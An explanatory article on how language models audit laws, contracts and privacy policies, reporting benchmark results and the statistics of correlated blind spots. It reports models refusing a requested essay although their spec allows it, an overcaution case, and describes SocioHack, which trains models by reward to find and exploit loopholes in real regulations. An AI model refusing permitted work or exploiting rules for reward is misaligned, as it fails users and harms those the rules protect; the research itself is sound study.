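# Shared blind spots when language models check laws, contracts and policies for flaws

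## What does it mean for a language model to audit a rule?

A rule audit is a search of a law, contract or policy for flaws before anyone exploits or disputes them. Lawyers and legislative drafters have always done this by reading. Governments, companies and researchers now also use language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, because a model can read through a regulatory code in hours. The auditor is whatever does the search, whether a person, a software tool, or a model with a particular prompt and settings.

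Every auditor misses some flaws, but the worry specific to language models is that many institutions may miss the same flaw at once, because a few companies supply the models behind many different products.

### Kinds of flaw

The word "flaw" covers ambiguities, contradictions, gaps, unlawful terms and loopholes. An ambiguity is wording that two readers can reasonably interpret differently. *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?*, an essay from the newsletter Free Systems, retells the textbook case. In 1863 a Liverpool merchant sold 125 bales of cotton to arrive "ex Peerless from Bombay", but two ships called Peerless sailed that route that season, one in October and one in December. The buyer and seller had different ships in mind, and the court held that they had no agreement.

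A contradiction is a pair of provisions that cannot both hold, such as a lease that makes the landlord pay for repairs in clause 4 and the tenant in clause 9. A gap is a case that the rule should cover but doesn't. For example, according to a researcher cited in StateScoop's *States could use AI to keep their own AI policies up to date* (2026), Georgia's policy on the use of AI by state employees did not adequately account for AI agents, which are programs that take actions for a user rather than only answering questions.

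An unlawful term conflicts with a higher law. In *AI-Empowered Regulatory Reform*, Reeve Bull, the former director of Virginia's regulatory office, gives the example of an agency that charges a $200 fee when the statute authorizes $100. A loophole lets someone follow the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. For example, a driver can obey a two-hour parking limit by moving one space along every two hours. Some loopholes are deliberate. The essay *AI-Generated Law* (2025) uses the political scientist Amy McKay's term "microlegislation" for loopholes that human readers may not notice until they take effect.

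The labels overlap. The $200 fee is both a contradiction and an unlawful term, and someone who read only the regulation would see nothing wrong with it.

### A returns policy with at least seven flaws

A shop might have this returns policy: "Customers may cancel within 14 days of delivery. Opened items cannot be returned. Digital items are delivered at purchase." It looks harmless, and most orders would go through without trouble.

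| Flaw | Kind | A case that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| "Opened" has no definition | Ambiguity | A customer cuts the tape on the shipping carton but leaves the product's own seal intact |
| A right to cancel sits beside a ban on returns | Contradiction | A customer unwraps a kettle and cancels on day three; the sale is off, but the kettle cannot go back |
| No rule for bundles of physical and digital goods | Gap | A console comes with a download code; the code counts as delivered today and the console arrives in nine days |
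| "Delivery" of a split order is unclear | Ambiguity | Two parcels from one order arrive a week apart |
| A digital item counts as delivered before it works | Loophole for the shop | A game bought in March unlocks in May, long after the 14 days have run out |
| Nobody can "open" a download | Loophole for the customer | A customer watches a film and cancels the next day |
| No exception for faulty goods | Unlawful term in many countries | The kettle does not heat, which the customer learned by opening the box |

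A careful reader notices the problem with "opened" at once. The bundle and the unreleased game are harder to spot because nothing in the wording looks odd, so the reader has to imagine an order that the shop did not have in mind. Another reader could probably add an eighth flaw, and nobody can prove that a list like this is complete. That makes auditors hard to score, since we can't be sure how many flaws there were to find.

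### How a model produces a finding

A large language model generates text by predicting the most likely sequence of words (Vanderbilt University, 2025). Its developer trains it by adjusting a very large set of internal numbers until its predictions fit a vast amount of text. Ordinary use after training does not change those numbers.

At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every word or piece of a word). Software then draws one word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This random draw is called sampling, and it is why the same question can get different answers. Temperature is the setting that controls how often less likely words are drawn. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one.

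Suppose a model has begun its answer with "The main problem is the word", and at temperature 1 it gives "opened" a probability of 70%, "cancel" 20% and "delivered" 10%. At temperature 0.5 these probabilities become about 91%, 7% and 2%, and at temperature 2 about 52%, 28% and 20%. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the audit more repeatable but unusual findings rarer, while raising it brings up both unusual findings and mistakes more often.

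After a model's initial training on text, developers put it through post-training before releasing it. This includes fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training strengthens whatever scores well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare the answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they rate highly. Post-training therefore changes the probabilities from which a model's words are sampled when it audits a rule.

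### From the text to the repair

An audit starts with the text and a prompt, the written instruction on what to look for. The prompt may also include material to compare the text with, such as consumer law for the returns policy. Without it, finding the problem with faulty goods depends on what the model retained from training. The Virginia Office of Regulatory Management's *End of Administration Report* (2026) describes this difficulty across the state's regulatory code. Each section cites at least one authorizing statute, but the citations are often incomplete. When a citation is missing, the AI tool must scan all of Virginia and federal law, which takes a long time and tends to produce false positives (reports of flaws that are not real).

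Small choices in the prompt matter too. *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?* collected 10,000 of the rules that the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket use to decide who has won a bet. With Claude's help, the researchers listed ten kinds of weakness, then had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 score a large sample of the rules on each, from 0 for clear to 3 for severely ambiguous. An early prompt named examples of institutions that settle bets, such as the Fed, FIFA and Billboard. GPT-4.1 fixated on those names and did badly with comparable institutions in other fields, so the researchers replaced the examples with general descriptions. Given one disputed rule and one undisputed rule, a statistical model trained on the final scores picked out the disputed one about three times in four. But the researchers could correct the early prompt only because they noticed its failure. If they and Claude had both overlooked a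 kind of weakness, GPT-4.1 would not have scored the rules on it, and there would have been no bad scores to notice.

Next the user samples one or more answers. One answer on the returns policy might list the undefined term "opened", the kettle and the split order, while a second might omit the split order and add the bundle. A person or another model then merges duplicates to produce the pooled findings, which are all the flaws that at least one answer reported. Merging takes judgment because findings such as "The policy does not define opened" and "customers cannot inspect goods without losing their rights" could count as one flaw or two, and the choice changes every later count.

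People then check the pooled findings. Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real, and recall is the share of real flaws that the audit reported. Human checking improves precision because reviewers throw out the false reports. It doesn't improve recall unless they also read the rule afresh, which takes up time that using AI was meant to save. Bull writes that people process AI-generated material far faster than they could produce it, which is much of the reason to use AI. A reviewer working through a list of findings has no reason to think of the unreleased game if it isn't on the list.

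The last step is to repair the rule. The repaired version needs its own audit, because a repair can introduce new gaps. For example, the shop might replace its second sentence with "Customers cannot return an item once they have broken the manufacturer's seal." That settles the question about the shipping carton but doesn't address the many goods that have no seal.

### Who runs such audits

Virginia has the best-documented government case. In July 2025 its governor ordered a review in which an AI tool would scan every regulation and guidance document, flag contradictions with statute and identify redundancies, according to the Office of the Governor of Virginia's *Governor Glenn Youngkin Issues Executive Order 51* (2025). The review was mainly meant to cut regulation, and finding flaws was part of that. The Virginia Office of Regulatory Management counted 335,511 requirements in the code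 and had a staff of four, which helps explain the appeal of AI, though the agencies did much of the work. The contractor, a start-up called Vulcan Technologies, had a three-month contract worth $150,000, according to VPM News' *Youngkin turns to AI firm* (2025). Its product splits the law into separate provisions, and its chief executive says "thousands of" AI agents then work at the same time to determine what could change. The governor's order also directs agencies to keep using AI when they review each regulation, which they must do every four years.

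Georgia's audit is newer and smaller. Fellows of the Aspen Policy Academy worked with the state's technology authority on a tool called COMPASS, which compares Georgia's AI policies with those of other states and with outside guidance. StateScoop reported in December 2026 that the tool had produced 36 proposed updates, 12 of which went on to staff review. Staff may pass over a correct finding that matters little, so that ratio doesn't measure the tool's precision. The tool links each recommendation to a source that an official can check, which helps guard against invented findings. But comparing policies can't reveal a gap that all of them share.

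Lawyers in private practice get these audits through other software. Anthropic's guide for legal teams describes legal technology companies that build Claude into contract-management systems, and gives the example of a review agent that sorts thousands of incoming confidentiality agreements.

AI developers also write rules for their own models. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, the guidelines that its models learn to follow. The most thorough public audit of it is *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), by researchers in a program run by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, with collaborators at Thinking Machines Lab. They generated more than 300,000 user requests that set two values against each other. In one, the user asks whether an internet company should charge poor rural customers less, which pits social equity against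 business effectiveness. Twelve models from four developers answered, and the researchers scored from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favored a given value. They reasoned that models trained on similar principles should diverge sharply only if the principles are unclear.

The test confirmed this. All five OpenAI models checked against the Model Spec broke it together 5 to 13 times more often on the requests that had divided the models. Many of those requests exposed a contradiction in the spec. For example, the instruction to assume that users mean well conflicts with safety restrictions when someone asks for risky information that may have a legitimate research use.

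Disagreement is a clever but incomplete signal, because a contradiction that all twelve models resolve the same way would not stand out. The researchers also concede that they drew their list of values from conversations with Claude and that Claude models did most of the judging.

### How few models stand behind them

Legal software companies are fairly open about whose models they use. Harvey, a platform for law firms, runs on models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (Grupen, 2026, *Why Harvey is Multi-Model by Design*), and the list of models it updated in May 2026 includes only those three suppliers. Harvey says its system splits a request into smaller tasks, selects a model and combines the outputs, so a given contract clause may well pass through only one model.

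Goodman's *US government's clashes with AI pioneers over national security* reports that Thomson Reuters has rebuilt its legal assistant CoCounsel on Anthropic's software for making agents. The article also shows how one supplier's problems can affect all its customers. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two most capable models, and the company complied by switching both off for everyone.

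The models used in the government audits are undisclosed. The governor's office, Bull and VPM News do not name the one that Vulcan used in Virginia. Y Combinator's company profile, *Vulcan Technologies*, advertises "frontier AI", which usually means the strongest general-purpose models but does not identify a supplier. Vulcan's chief executive told VPM News that San Francisco also uses the tool, so at least two governments share an auditing tool whose underlying model is undisclosed. StateScoop does not name the model in COMPASS either, although the fellows have published the code for other governments to adapt.

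US agencies use AI to draft regulations but do not acknowledge it in specific rulemakings, according to an abstract by the law professor Bridget Dooling, posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026).

Some organizations, however, are developing their own models. France has trained one for legislative work, according to *AI-Generated Law*, and Goodman reports that Thomson Reuters is testing its own and that Harvey helps law firms build theirs. A small number of suppliers also doesn't prove that the models behave alike, since Zhang and colleagues found large differences even between models from the same company. The evidence supports only the claim that several well-known legal products depend on the same few suppliers. It doesn't include market shares, and it offers little basis for even a guess about which suppliers public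 bodies use.

Whether this dependence matters is a separate question from how good the models are. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan have given a formal theory of such dependence, which they call "algorithmic monoculture". Suppose a hundred shops adopt the returns policy above, and each has it audited by a different, mediocre auditor. Every shop keeps a few flaws, but not the same few, so a customer who discovers the trick with the film in one shop can't count on it working in the next. If all hundred shops instead use one model, and it misses the problem with downloads, the trick works in every shop. The average number of flaws left per shop may be the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires a record of which flaws each auditor missed, not just average recall.

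## How many flaws do models find, and do they find the same ones?

Measuring an audit's recall, the share of real flaws it finds, requires a list of those flaws. Researchers usually get one by planting flaws in a contract or statute. They can also take an old rule whose loopholes were discovered later, remove the amendments that closed them, and see whether a model finds the loopholes. Either way, the list includes only flaws that some person or model has already thought of.

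Headline scores on these tests range from about 2% to 61%. The models differ in ability, but much of the spread comes from how researchers made the list of flaws and how many attempts they counted.

### Recall against a known list

The highest score comes from SocioHack, a test that Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) describe in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They built it mainly to warn that models trained to earn rewards may learn to exploit society's rules without anyone asking them to. The test also shows how well a model can audit a rule.

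SocioHack contains 72 simulated rule systems. Thirty-two come from real regulations, such as the US rule on share trading by company insiders. The researchers removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes and kept them as the answer key. For another 20 systems, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 planted loopholes of a chosen type and people checked the results. The remaining 20 retell those planted cases in invented worlds, such as a magical academy, where knowledge of real institutions is little help.

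The main model, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, read the rules and a scoring rubric and had to write a plan that would score well. In the system about airline tickets, for example, a traveler earns one point for each dollar saved and fifty for arriving. In each round of training, Qwen wrote six plans. Google's Gemini 3 Flash matched each plan to actions on a list that Qwen could not see, worked out the consequences and added up the score. A plan that broke the rules earned no reward. A valid plan earned 0.5, or 1 if it beat the best score so far, plus up to 1 more for its rank among the valid plans. Training then made Qwen more likely to write plans like the best-rewarded ones. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote a new rule to close each loophole that had worked, so Qwen had to look for different loopholes in the next round.

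After ten rounds, or 60 plans per system, the trained model had rediscovered an average of 61% of the amended loopholes across the 32 real regulations. The untrained model reached 54% with the same number of plans. Of the strategies the trained model found, 91% matched an amendment. Liu and colleagues then trained four other models in the same way, two from Alibaba and two from Google, and these rediscovered 46% to 52% of the loopholes.

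The 61% is probably too high. Liu and colleagues concede that the matching may give broad strategies too much credit. On average, the first successful plan alone matched 44% of the amendments. In the airline case, one plan matched nine out of ten. It mixed advice on routes, fuel surcharges, luggage and frequent-flyer accounts, and Gemini 3 Flash, which also did the matching, gave credit for each. A legislator who received that plan would still have to work out which rules needed changing. Two annotators checked 100 of the matches and non-matches. They agreed with each other on only 83%, and a third person settled the rest. The final human verdict agreed with Gemini on 93 of the 100.

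Models may also have found some loopholes by recalling their training data. The researchers collected the loopholes from news reports, forums and policy documents, which is the kind of text that models train on. In the drug-patent system, the model's first discoveries followed the order in which the United States had dealt with the real loopholes, in 2003 and then 2013. Later ones matched restrictions that were still bills in Congress in 2026. Liu and colleagues treat this as a sign that the search goes beyond the historical record, but a model trained on text about the debate could have produced the same sequence. However, recall was 52% both on planted loopholes in realistic settings and on the same loopholes retold in invented worlds, so recognizing a familiar institution can't fully explain the results.

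*Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) presents a harder test, set by lawyers. Its title comes from software security, where a zero-day is a flaw that the developer does not know about. The paper's main example is from Australia, whose constitution has barred dual citizens from parliament since 1901. Nobody noticed how far the rule reached until 2017, when it emerged that several countries' citizenship rules had made sitting members ineligible. The deputy prime minister had to resign, and the disruption lasted about 18 months.

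To imitate such flaws, volunteer lawyers chose statutes in their own fields, found a clause that much else depended on, and made a small change that had a plausible purpose but broke the law's main function. Each puzzle took three to ten hours to make. In one, slightly narrower definitions meant that the act no longer covered conduct most people would expect to be illegal. The new definitions still fit the ordinary meaning of the words, so only someone who traced them through the later sections would see the problem. The models received both the original law and the modified act, and had to find what would seriously impair the modified act.

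Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest success rate, at 10%. OpenAI's o3 reached 6.7%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 2.2%, and OpenAI's o4-mini 1.9%. The ranking is unreliable because the margin of error on the top score was 13.5 percentage points.

These are rates per attempt, whereas SocioHack pooled the findings from 60 plans. *Legal Zero-Days as a Novel Security Risk for AI Agents* (Diakopoulos, 2026) summarizes the later journal version, in which models solved five of the nine listed puzzles at least some of the time. Pooled over every model and attempt, recall was five out of nine, or 56%. That is close to SocioHack's 61%, but the tests have little else in common, and nine puzzles give only a rough estimate.

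SocioHack's scoring can also overcount flaws, because it could give one broad plan credit for several loopholes. Sadler and Sherburn's scoring can undercount them, because it accepted only one answer per puzzle and gave no credit for a different, genuine flaw in the act. Their models had no web search, and Diakopoulos expects it would have helped a great deal. But the lawyers also cut the statutes down to the parts needed to solve the puzzle, so the models didn't have to do the much longer search that a real audit requires. Sadler and Sherburn write that the models fell well short of human experts, but they report no scores for lawyers. All six models date from the first half of 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

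### Omissions and checklists

CLAUSE, a collection of about 7,500 altered contracts, provides the most detailed results by type of flaw. In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) describe how they had Gemini 2.0 Flash plant roughly 24,000 flaws in commercial contracts and confidentiality agreements. In one case, it changed a promise to act in good faith to a promise to attempt to do so, which conflicts with California's commercial code. In another, it limited the definition of "content" to text and images, although a later section granted the right to perform that content in public. Gemini 2.5 Flash screened the changes, and three language-technology researchers reviewed a quarter of them and accepted nearly 99% of those.

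The flaws fall into five types, two of which need defining. "Mismatched terminology" means that a contract uses different terms for the same thing, or uses a term in a way that doesn't match its legal definition. A structural flaw is a problem of organization, such as a broken cross-reference or a required disclosure in a misleading place. Each flaw conflicts either with another part of the contract or with US law.

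The table shows the percentage of flaws each model located in commercial contracts when given definitions of the five flaw types but no worked example. The first number in each cell is for conflicts within the contract, and the second is for conflicts with US law.

| Type of flaw | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 28 / 10 | 36 / 17 | 41 / 44 | 51 / 50 |
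| Inconsistency | 27 / 19 | 38 / 23 | 41 / 41 | 45 / 31 |
| Mismatched terminology | 20 / 23 | 26 / 33 | 31 / 58 | 45 / 58 |
| Omission | 19 / 13 | 23 / 25 | 29 / 36 | 41 / 34 |
| Structural flaw | 32 / 29 | 32 / 43 | 51 / 56 | 57 / 54 |

No model found more than 58% of any type. Most scores were somewhat higher on the confidentiality agreements, where the best was 73%.

In the first results, omissions and mismatched terminology were the hardest types of conflict within the contract for all four models, which come from three developers (OpenAI, Meta and Google). The same two types were hardest in the confidentiality agreements. Omissions are probably hard because there is no odd wording to react to, as with the missing rule on bundles in the shop's returns policy.

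This only hints at a shared blind spot, because the percentages don't show whether the models missed the same omissions in the same contracts. The scoring may also have lowered the results for omissions, since a hit required the model to quote at least one sentence from the altered passage, and a missing clause leaves less to quote. The pattern doesn't appear for conflicts with US law in the commercial contracts, where GPT-4o mini and Llama did worst on ambiguities, Gemini 2.0 Flash on omissions and Gemini 2.5 Flash on inconsistencies.

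False reports were common. Between 45% and 92% of the passages that models flagged in the commercial contracts matched no planted flaw, depending on the model and the type of flaw. Some of these reports may have been correct, since real contracts have flaws of their own, but a simpler test gives reason for doubt. When the models only had to decide whether a contract contained any discrepancy, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged more than 90% of the altered commercial contracts. It also flagged nearly all the unaltered ones, so only about half of its answers were right.

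A larger problem for the question of shared blind spots is that Gemini 2.0 Flash planted the flaws in CLAUSE and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked them, so the benchmark contains flaws that the first could invent and the second could recognize. These two models also scored highest on it. If language models rarely produce or detect a certain kind of flaw, a benchmark written by a language model will contain few examples of it, and the scores will overstate how well models find flaws.

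Omissions are much easier to find when the law says what must be included. Article 13 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lists what a company must tell people when it collects their data. Aryal, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs*, checked the privacy policies of ten popular apps against Article 13 by hand, then gave the same task to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With a prompt that described the task but did not spell out the requirements, both models reached 100% recall. Precision was 89% for GPT-5.2 and 74% for Gemini. An older classifier built for this purpose had 40% recall and 59% precision.

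These models are newer and stronger than the ones that CLAUSE tested, so the checklist alone doesn't explain the result. Still, the result suggests that models can find missing text when they have a standard list to compare the document with. Article 13 is short and well known, but there is no official list of the orders a shop's returns policy should cover.

### Findings that were on no list

Some researchers have used models to look for new flaws instead of testing them on known ones. Felix Ringe and colleagues used language models to search German law. In a statement on Ringe's website, quoted in *AIs Hacking the Law* (Schneier, 2026), they report "a substantial number of vulnerabilities" that, as far as they know, no one had recorded before. They have published only a selection that they believe would not do serious harm if exploited.

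This is useful evidence because no answer key limited the search, and it suggests that models can do more than rediscover familiar loopholes. But the statement gives neither a total nor an error rate, and it can't show what the models overlooked. According to the statement, courts also neutralize most such exploits through interpretation, so a loophole that the text seems to allow may still fail in court.

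In SocioHack's 32 real regulations, about 13% of the model's distinct strategies matched no amendment. Some of these may be new loopholes and others useless. Gemini 3 Flash rated how feasible the strategies were, but Liu and colleagues report no review by lawyers and say an expert should check any proposed loophole before anyone acts on it.

They also ran a longer experiment, which shows that the number of loopholes a model finds is a poor guide to coverage. On five of the real regulations, they extended training from 10 rounds to 100. The number of distinct loopholes kept rising and reached 65 for airline tickets, but the model still had not matched all the known amendments for any of the five. It matched 70% of them for airline tickets and only 30% for the salary cap in professional basketball.

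Disputes offer another check on unlisted flaws because they come from people with something at stake, not from a model. *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?* used this check in its prediction-market study and found that GPT-4.1's scores for a rule's wording helped predict whether the rule would be disputed. When the researchers graded the rules by predicted risk, those with the worst grade were 3.4 times as likely to end in a dispute as those with the best. The strongest predictors of a dispute were a vague central question, doubt about which person or organization counts, and no named source for settling the bet.

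So at least some of what GPT-4.1 flagged corresponds to trouble that people ran into. The researchers caution that GPT-4.1 may have known about some of the disputes from its training, and that events that are hard to call may be both harder to write rules for and more likely to cause arguments. The study also misses flaws that haven't led to a dispute, either because the event turned out to be clear-cut or because nobody has exploited them yet.

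### Four audits of ten privacy policies

Few studies of written rules directly address whether models find the same flaws. The best evidence comes from another part of the work by Aryal and colleagues. It used the same ten privacy policies, about 53,000 words in total, from apps such as TikTok, WhatsApp, Shein and ChatGPT. This time the task was to find contradictions, such as a statement that the company collects no personal information and a later one that it collects email addresses.

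GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each did the task with a bare prompt, which only described it, and a detailed prompt, which also defined what counts as a contradiction. Two of the researchers judged every report. They agreed about 90% of the time and counted borderline cases as false.

| Auditor | Contradictions reported | Judged real | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, bare prompt | 35 | 6 | 17% |
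| Gemini 2.5 Pro, detailed prompt | 28 | 7 | 25% |
| GPT-5.2, bare prompt | 44 | 4 | 9% |
| GPT-5.2, detailed prompt | 19 | 5 | 26% |
| PolicyLint (older rule-based tool) | 5 | 0 | 0% |

PolicyLint's five reports were all about Shein's policy, and all were wrong. PoliGraph, another older tool, filters PolicyLint's results and correctly removed all five.

The models reported 120 contradictions by the researchers' count, and 18 were real. The rows for the models add up to 126, and the paper does not explain the difference. Fifteen of the real contradictions each turned up in only one of the four audits. The other three each turned up in at least two audits, but none turned up in all four. The rows contain 22 correct reports in total, which fits if two contradictions turned up twice and one turned up three times. The best audit found only 7 of the 18.

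The false reports usually came from misreading the policies rather than inventing text. More than 90% of the sentences the models quoted as evidence were in the policies, and the rest were mostly shortened or merged versions of real ones. For instance, one audit with the bare prompt reported a contradiction in WhatsApp's policy because it names an Irish company as the provider for European users but a US company as the contact for privacy questions. One real contradiction was in TikTok's policy. One passage says the company does not share personal information for a certain kind of targeted advertising, but a long sentence elsewhere says it shares information with business partners for purposes that include advertising. Gemini found this contradiction with both prompts.

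Aryal and colleagues conclude that combining models and prompts gives better coverage than relying on one. This holds for these policies, since a company that used only the best audit would have missed 11 of the 18 known contradictions, though it would have had far fewer false reports to read.

It's less clear that the two models look for different things. Changing the prompt also changed what each model found, and chance may have played a part. The researchers set the temperature to 0, which does not guarantee identical answers. They later repeated the task with the instructions split into two messages and got 124 reports with broadly similar precision, but they don't say how many of the contradictions were the same as before. If one model with the same prompt finds largely different contradictions on each run, low overlap between GPT-5.2 and Gemini doesn't show that they complement each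 other especially well, and a user might gain as much by running the same model again.

With only 18 contradictions in ten policies, judging a few borderline cases differently could noticeably change the overlap.

### When models agree

Zhang and colleagues used disagreement between models to find faults in OpenAI's Model Spec. Cases where all five OpenAI models broke the spec were 5 to 13 times more common among requests on which the models had disagreed.

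If five models give very different answers to a request, at least one of those answers should be acceptable under a clear and consistent rule. If none is, the rule may leave no acceptable answer. The researchers' judges faulted all five answers for 1.1% of requests in a random sample of 1,000, compared with 5.1% of 1,000 requests on which the OpenAI models had sharply disagreed. When the researchers grouped requests by how strongly those models disagreed, the rate rose from 0.7% in the lowest group to 9.7% in the highest.

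The judges were three language models, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which decided by majority vote. Any two of them gave the same verdict on roughly 70% of answers. Under a stricter standard, where an objection from any one judge is enough, the top rate rises from 9.7% to 49.4%. The direction of the result seems reliable, but the rates depend heavily on who is judging.

Zhang and colleagues also give an example of a flaw that this method misses. A user asks for an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. All five OpenAI models refuse, apparently because they put factual accuracy first. But the spec also says that no topic is off limits and tells models to present views from any point on a spectrum of opinion. In a similar example from the spec, the model should help a tobacco company with a business plan without raising moral concerns. The researchers see a conflict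 between two principles. Because the models all resolved it the same way, a search for disagreement would have missed it.

This conflict was noticed only because the judges compared the answers with the text of the spec. If the judges had also assumed that accuracy settles the matter, nothing in the data would have shown that the request was a problem. That was a real possibility, since o3 was both a judge and one of the five models tested, and the other two judges are models of the same general kind.

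Such cases may not be rare. More than 70,000 of the roughly 300,000 requests in the study produced substantial disagreement across the twelve models, but about three-quarters did not. Even if only a small share of those contained hidden faults, the total could be large.

### Missed by every model

The all-miss rate is the share of flaws that every auditor in a group fails to find. Calculating it requires an answer key and a record of which flaws each auditor found. SocioHack has an answer key and tests five models, but Liu and colleagues report only how much each model found, not which loopholes all five missed.

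The five models' totals barely narrow down how many of the amended loopholes all of them missed. The best model missed 39%, so the share missed by all five can't be higher than that. It would be exactly 39% if the other four found nothing that the best one overlooked. But each of those four found about half of the loopholes, so together they could easily have found everything the best one missed, which would make the share zero. Even a full list of which loopholes each model missed would describe only a narrow group, since all five models came from Alibaba or Google and went through the same training in the same simulator.

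Legal Zero-Days is the only test of written rules here with an all-miss rate, meaning the share of puzzles that no model solved. According to Diakopoulos, all six models failed the same four of the nine puzzles, a rate of 44%. They found the flaw in the other five between 3% and 30% of the time.

Bad luck is unlikely to explain the four failures. In the 2025 version of the study, Sadler and Sherburn gave three of the models 10 attempts at each puzzle and the other three 30. If the journal version uses the same runs, models from three competing developers failed all 120 attempts at each of the four puzzles. If each attempt had even a 3% chance of success, 120 failures would happen only about one time in 40.

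All six models missed four of the nine puzzles, but with so few puzzles, this 44% rate is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 14% to 79%. The lawyers also designed the puzzles to escape notice, so the rate describes unusually well-hidden flaws and is weak evidence about ordinary drafting mistakes. Some lawyers might have missed the same four puzzles. The models are old enough that current ones may solve puzzles that all six failed.

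These results make the privacy-policy study harder to interpret. Its four audits could share blind spots even though 15 of the 18 contradictions they found appeared in only one audit. Nobody has a complete list of the contradictions in those ten policies, so the 18 could be nearly all of them or a small part, and low overlap can even be a sign that many remain. If the policies contained another 40 contradictions of a kind that neither GPT-5.2 nor Gemini tends to notice, every number in the study would be the same.

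## How can auditors find different flaws and still share a blind spot?

Suppose a contract contains 100 flaws and five auditors each find half of them. If the misses are independent, meaning that one auditor missing a flaw doesn't change the chance that another misses it, the chance that all five miss a given flaw is 1/2 to the fifth power, or 1 in 32, so about 3 of the 100 flaws would escape everyone.

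Now suppose that 60 of the flaws are easy and 40 are hard. Each auditor has an 80% chance of finding each easy flaw and a 5% chance of finding each hard one. On average it finds 48 easy flaws and 2 hard ones, so its recall is still 50%. But the five auditors together now miss about 31 flaws, nearly all of them hard.

The auditors in this example don't influence one another. They share a blind spot only because the same flaws are hard for all of them. Each finds about 2 of the 40 hard flaws, and rarely the same 2. Together they find about 9, and 8 of those are each found by only one auditor. The auditors might therefore seem to complement each other well to someone who sees only those 9 and not the 31 that they all missed. The four audits of privacy policies showed a similar pattern, with most of the real contradictions each found in only one audit.

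The arithmetic is the same whether the 40 flaws are hard for everybody or only for language models, but the remedy depends on which it is. A lawyer might find half of the flaws that only models tend to miss, but might do no better than the models on flaws that are hard for everybody.

### When two auditors miss the same flaw

Error correlation, written r, measures how much more often two auditors fail on the same items than chance would produce. It is 0 when their misses are independent and 1 when they miss exactly the same flaws. If the auditors miss shares p1 and p2 of the flaws, the share that both miss is

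p1·p2 + r·√(p1(1 − p1)·p2(1 − p2))

If the two auditors' misses were independent, they would both miss a fraction p1·p2 of the flaws. Any excess comes from correlation. In the example, both auditors miss 4% of the easy flaws (20% of 20%) and about 90% of the hard ones, for a total of 38.5 out of 100 flaws. Independent misses would give 25, so the excess is 13.5 flaws in 100. The square root is 0.25, so r is 0.135/0.25, or 0.54.

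*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies this formula to pairs of models that judge the same claims, where the danger is that both accept a false one. The paper also gives the range of possible overlap, which can't exceed the share of flaws that the better auditor misses alone. If one auditor misses 10% of flaws and the other 5%, they jointly miss 0.5% when their errors are independent, and ten times as many, 5%, when the weaker auditor also misses every flaw the better one misses.

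Another measure is the share of the better auditor's errors that the other auditor exposes. In the 100-flaw example, the second auditor finds 11.5 of the 50 flaws that the first one missed, or 23%. An independent auditor with the same recall would find 25.

When choosing a second auditor, miss rates matter as well as correlation, and often matter more. Suppose a company replaces its second auditor with a model from another developer. The correlation falls from 0.54 to 0.3, but the new model misses 70% of the flaws instead of 50%. Of every 100 flaws, the number both auditors miss rises from 38.5 to about 42. If the new model had missed only 50%, the number would have fallen to 32.5. Reducing both auditors' miss rates from 50% to 40%, with the correlation still at 0.54, would have lowered it to 29. In practice, Gorbett and colleagues similarly found that pairing models from different families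 lowered the correlation but made little difference to how often both were wrong.

Correlations are also hard to compare between pairs of auditors. When one auditor misses 10% of flaws and the other misses 5%, the correlation between their misses can't exceed about 0.69, even if the worse auditor misses everything the better one misses. If two auditors had equal miss rates, a correlation of 0.69 would mean that each missed many flaws the other caught.

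### The effective number of auditors

Five correlated auditors carry less information than five independent ones. The effective number of auditors puts a figure on the loss. For k auditors with an average pairwise correlation of r, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Averaging k independent, equally noisy measurements reduces the variance (a measure of the noise) to 1/k of a single measurement's. If the measurements are correlated, the variance falls only to (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of a single measurement's, where r is the correlation between pairs. The effective number is how many independent measurements would give the same variance. The formula assumes that all pairs are about equally correlated.

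In the 100-flaw example, the effective number of auditors is 5/(1 + 4 × 0.54), or about 1.6. Adding auditors hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 1.85 here. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applies the same formula from survey statistics to panels of language models and finds that nine judges amount to about two effective votes.

The effective number is a poor guide to pooled findings, though, because a pooled list keeps a correct report from a single auditor, while an average gives it little weight. With fifty auditors the effective number would still be only 1.8, but together they would miss just 3 or so flaws, because a flaw that each auditor has a 5% chance of finding has a 92% chance of being found by at least one of them.

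### Why comparing pairs is not enough

A pooled list's coverage depends on the all-miss rate, the share of flaws that every auditor misses. The formula for joint misses gives this rate exactly for two auditors, but no formula based only on pairs can do so for three or more. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this limit for language models as a case of a long-known result in probability.

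The correlations between pairs of auditors don't determine how many flaws all of them miss. For example, if three auditors each miss 50 of 100 flaws and any two of them jointly miss 25, every pairwise correlation is zero. These counts arise if all three miss the same 25 flaws and each auditor misses another 25 on its own. They also arise if all three find the same 25 flaws and each pair misses a different 25 that the third auditor finds, in which case no flaw escapes all three.

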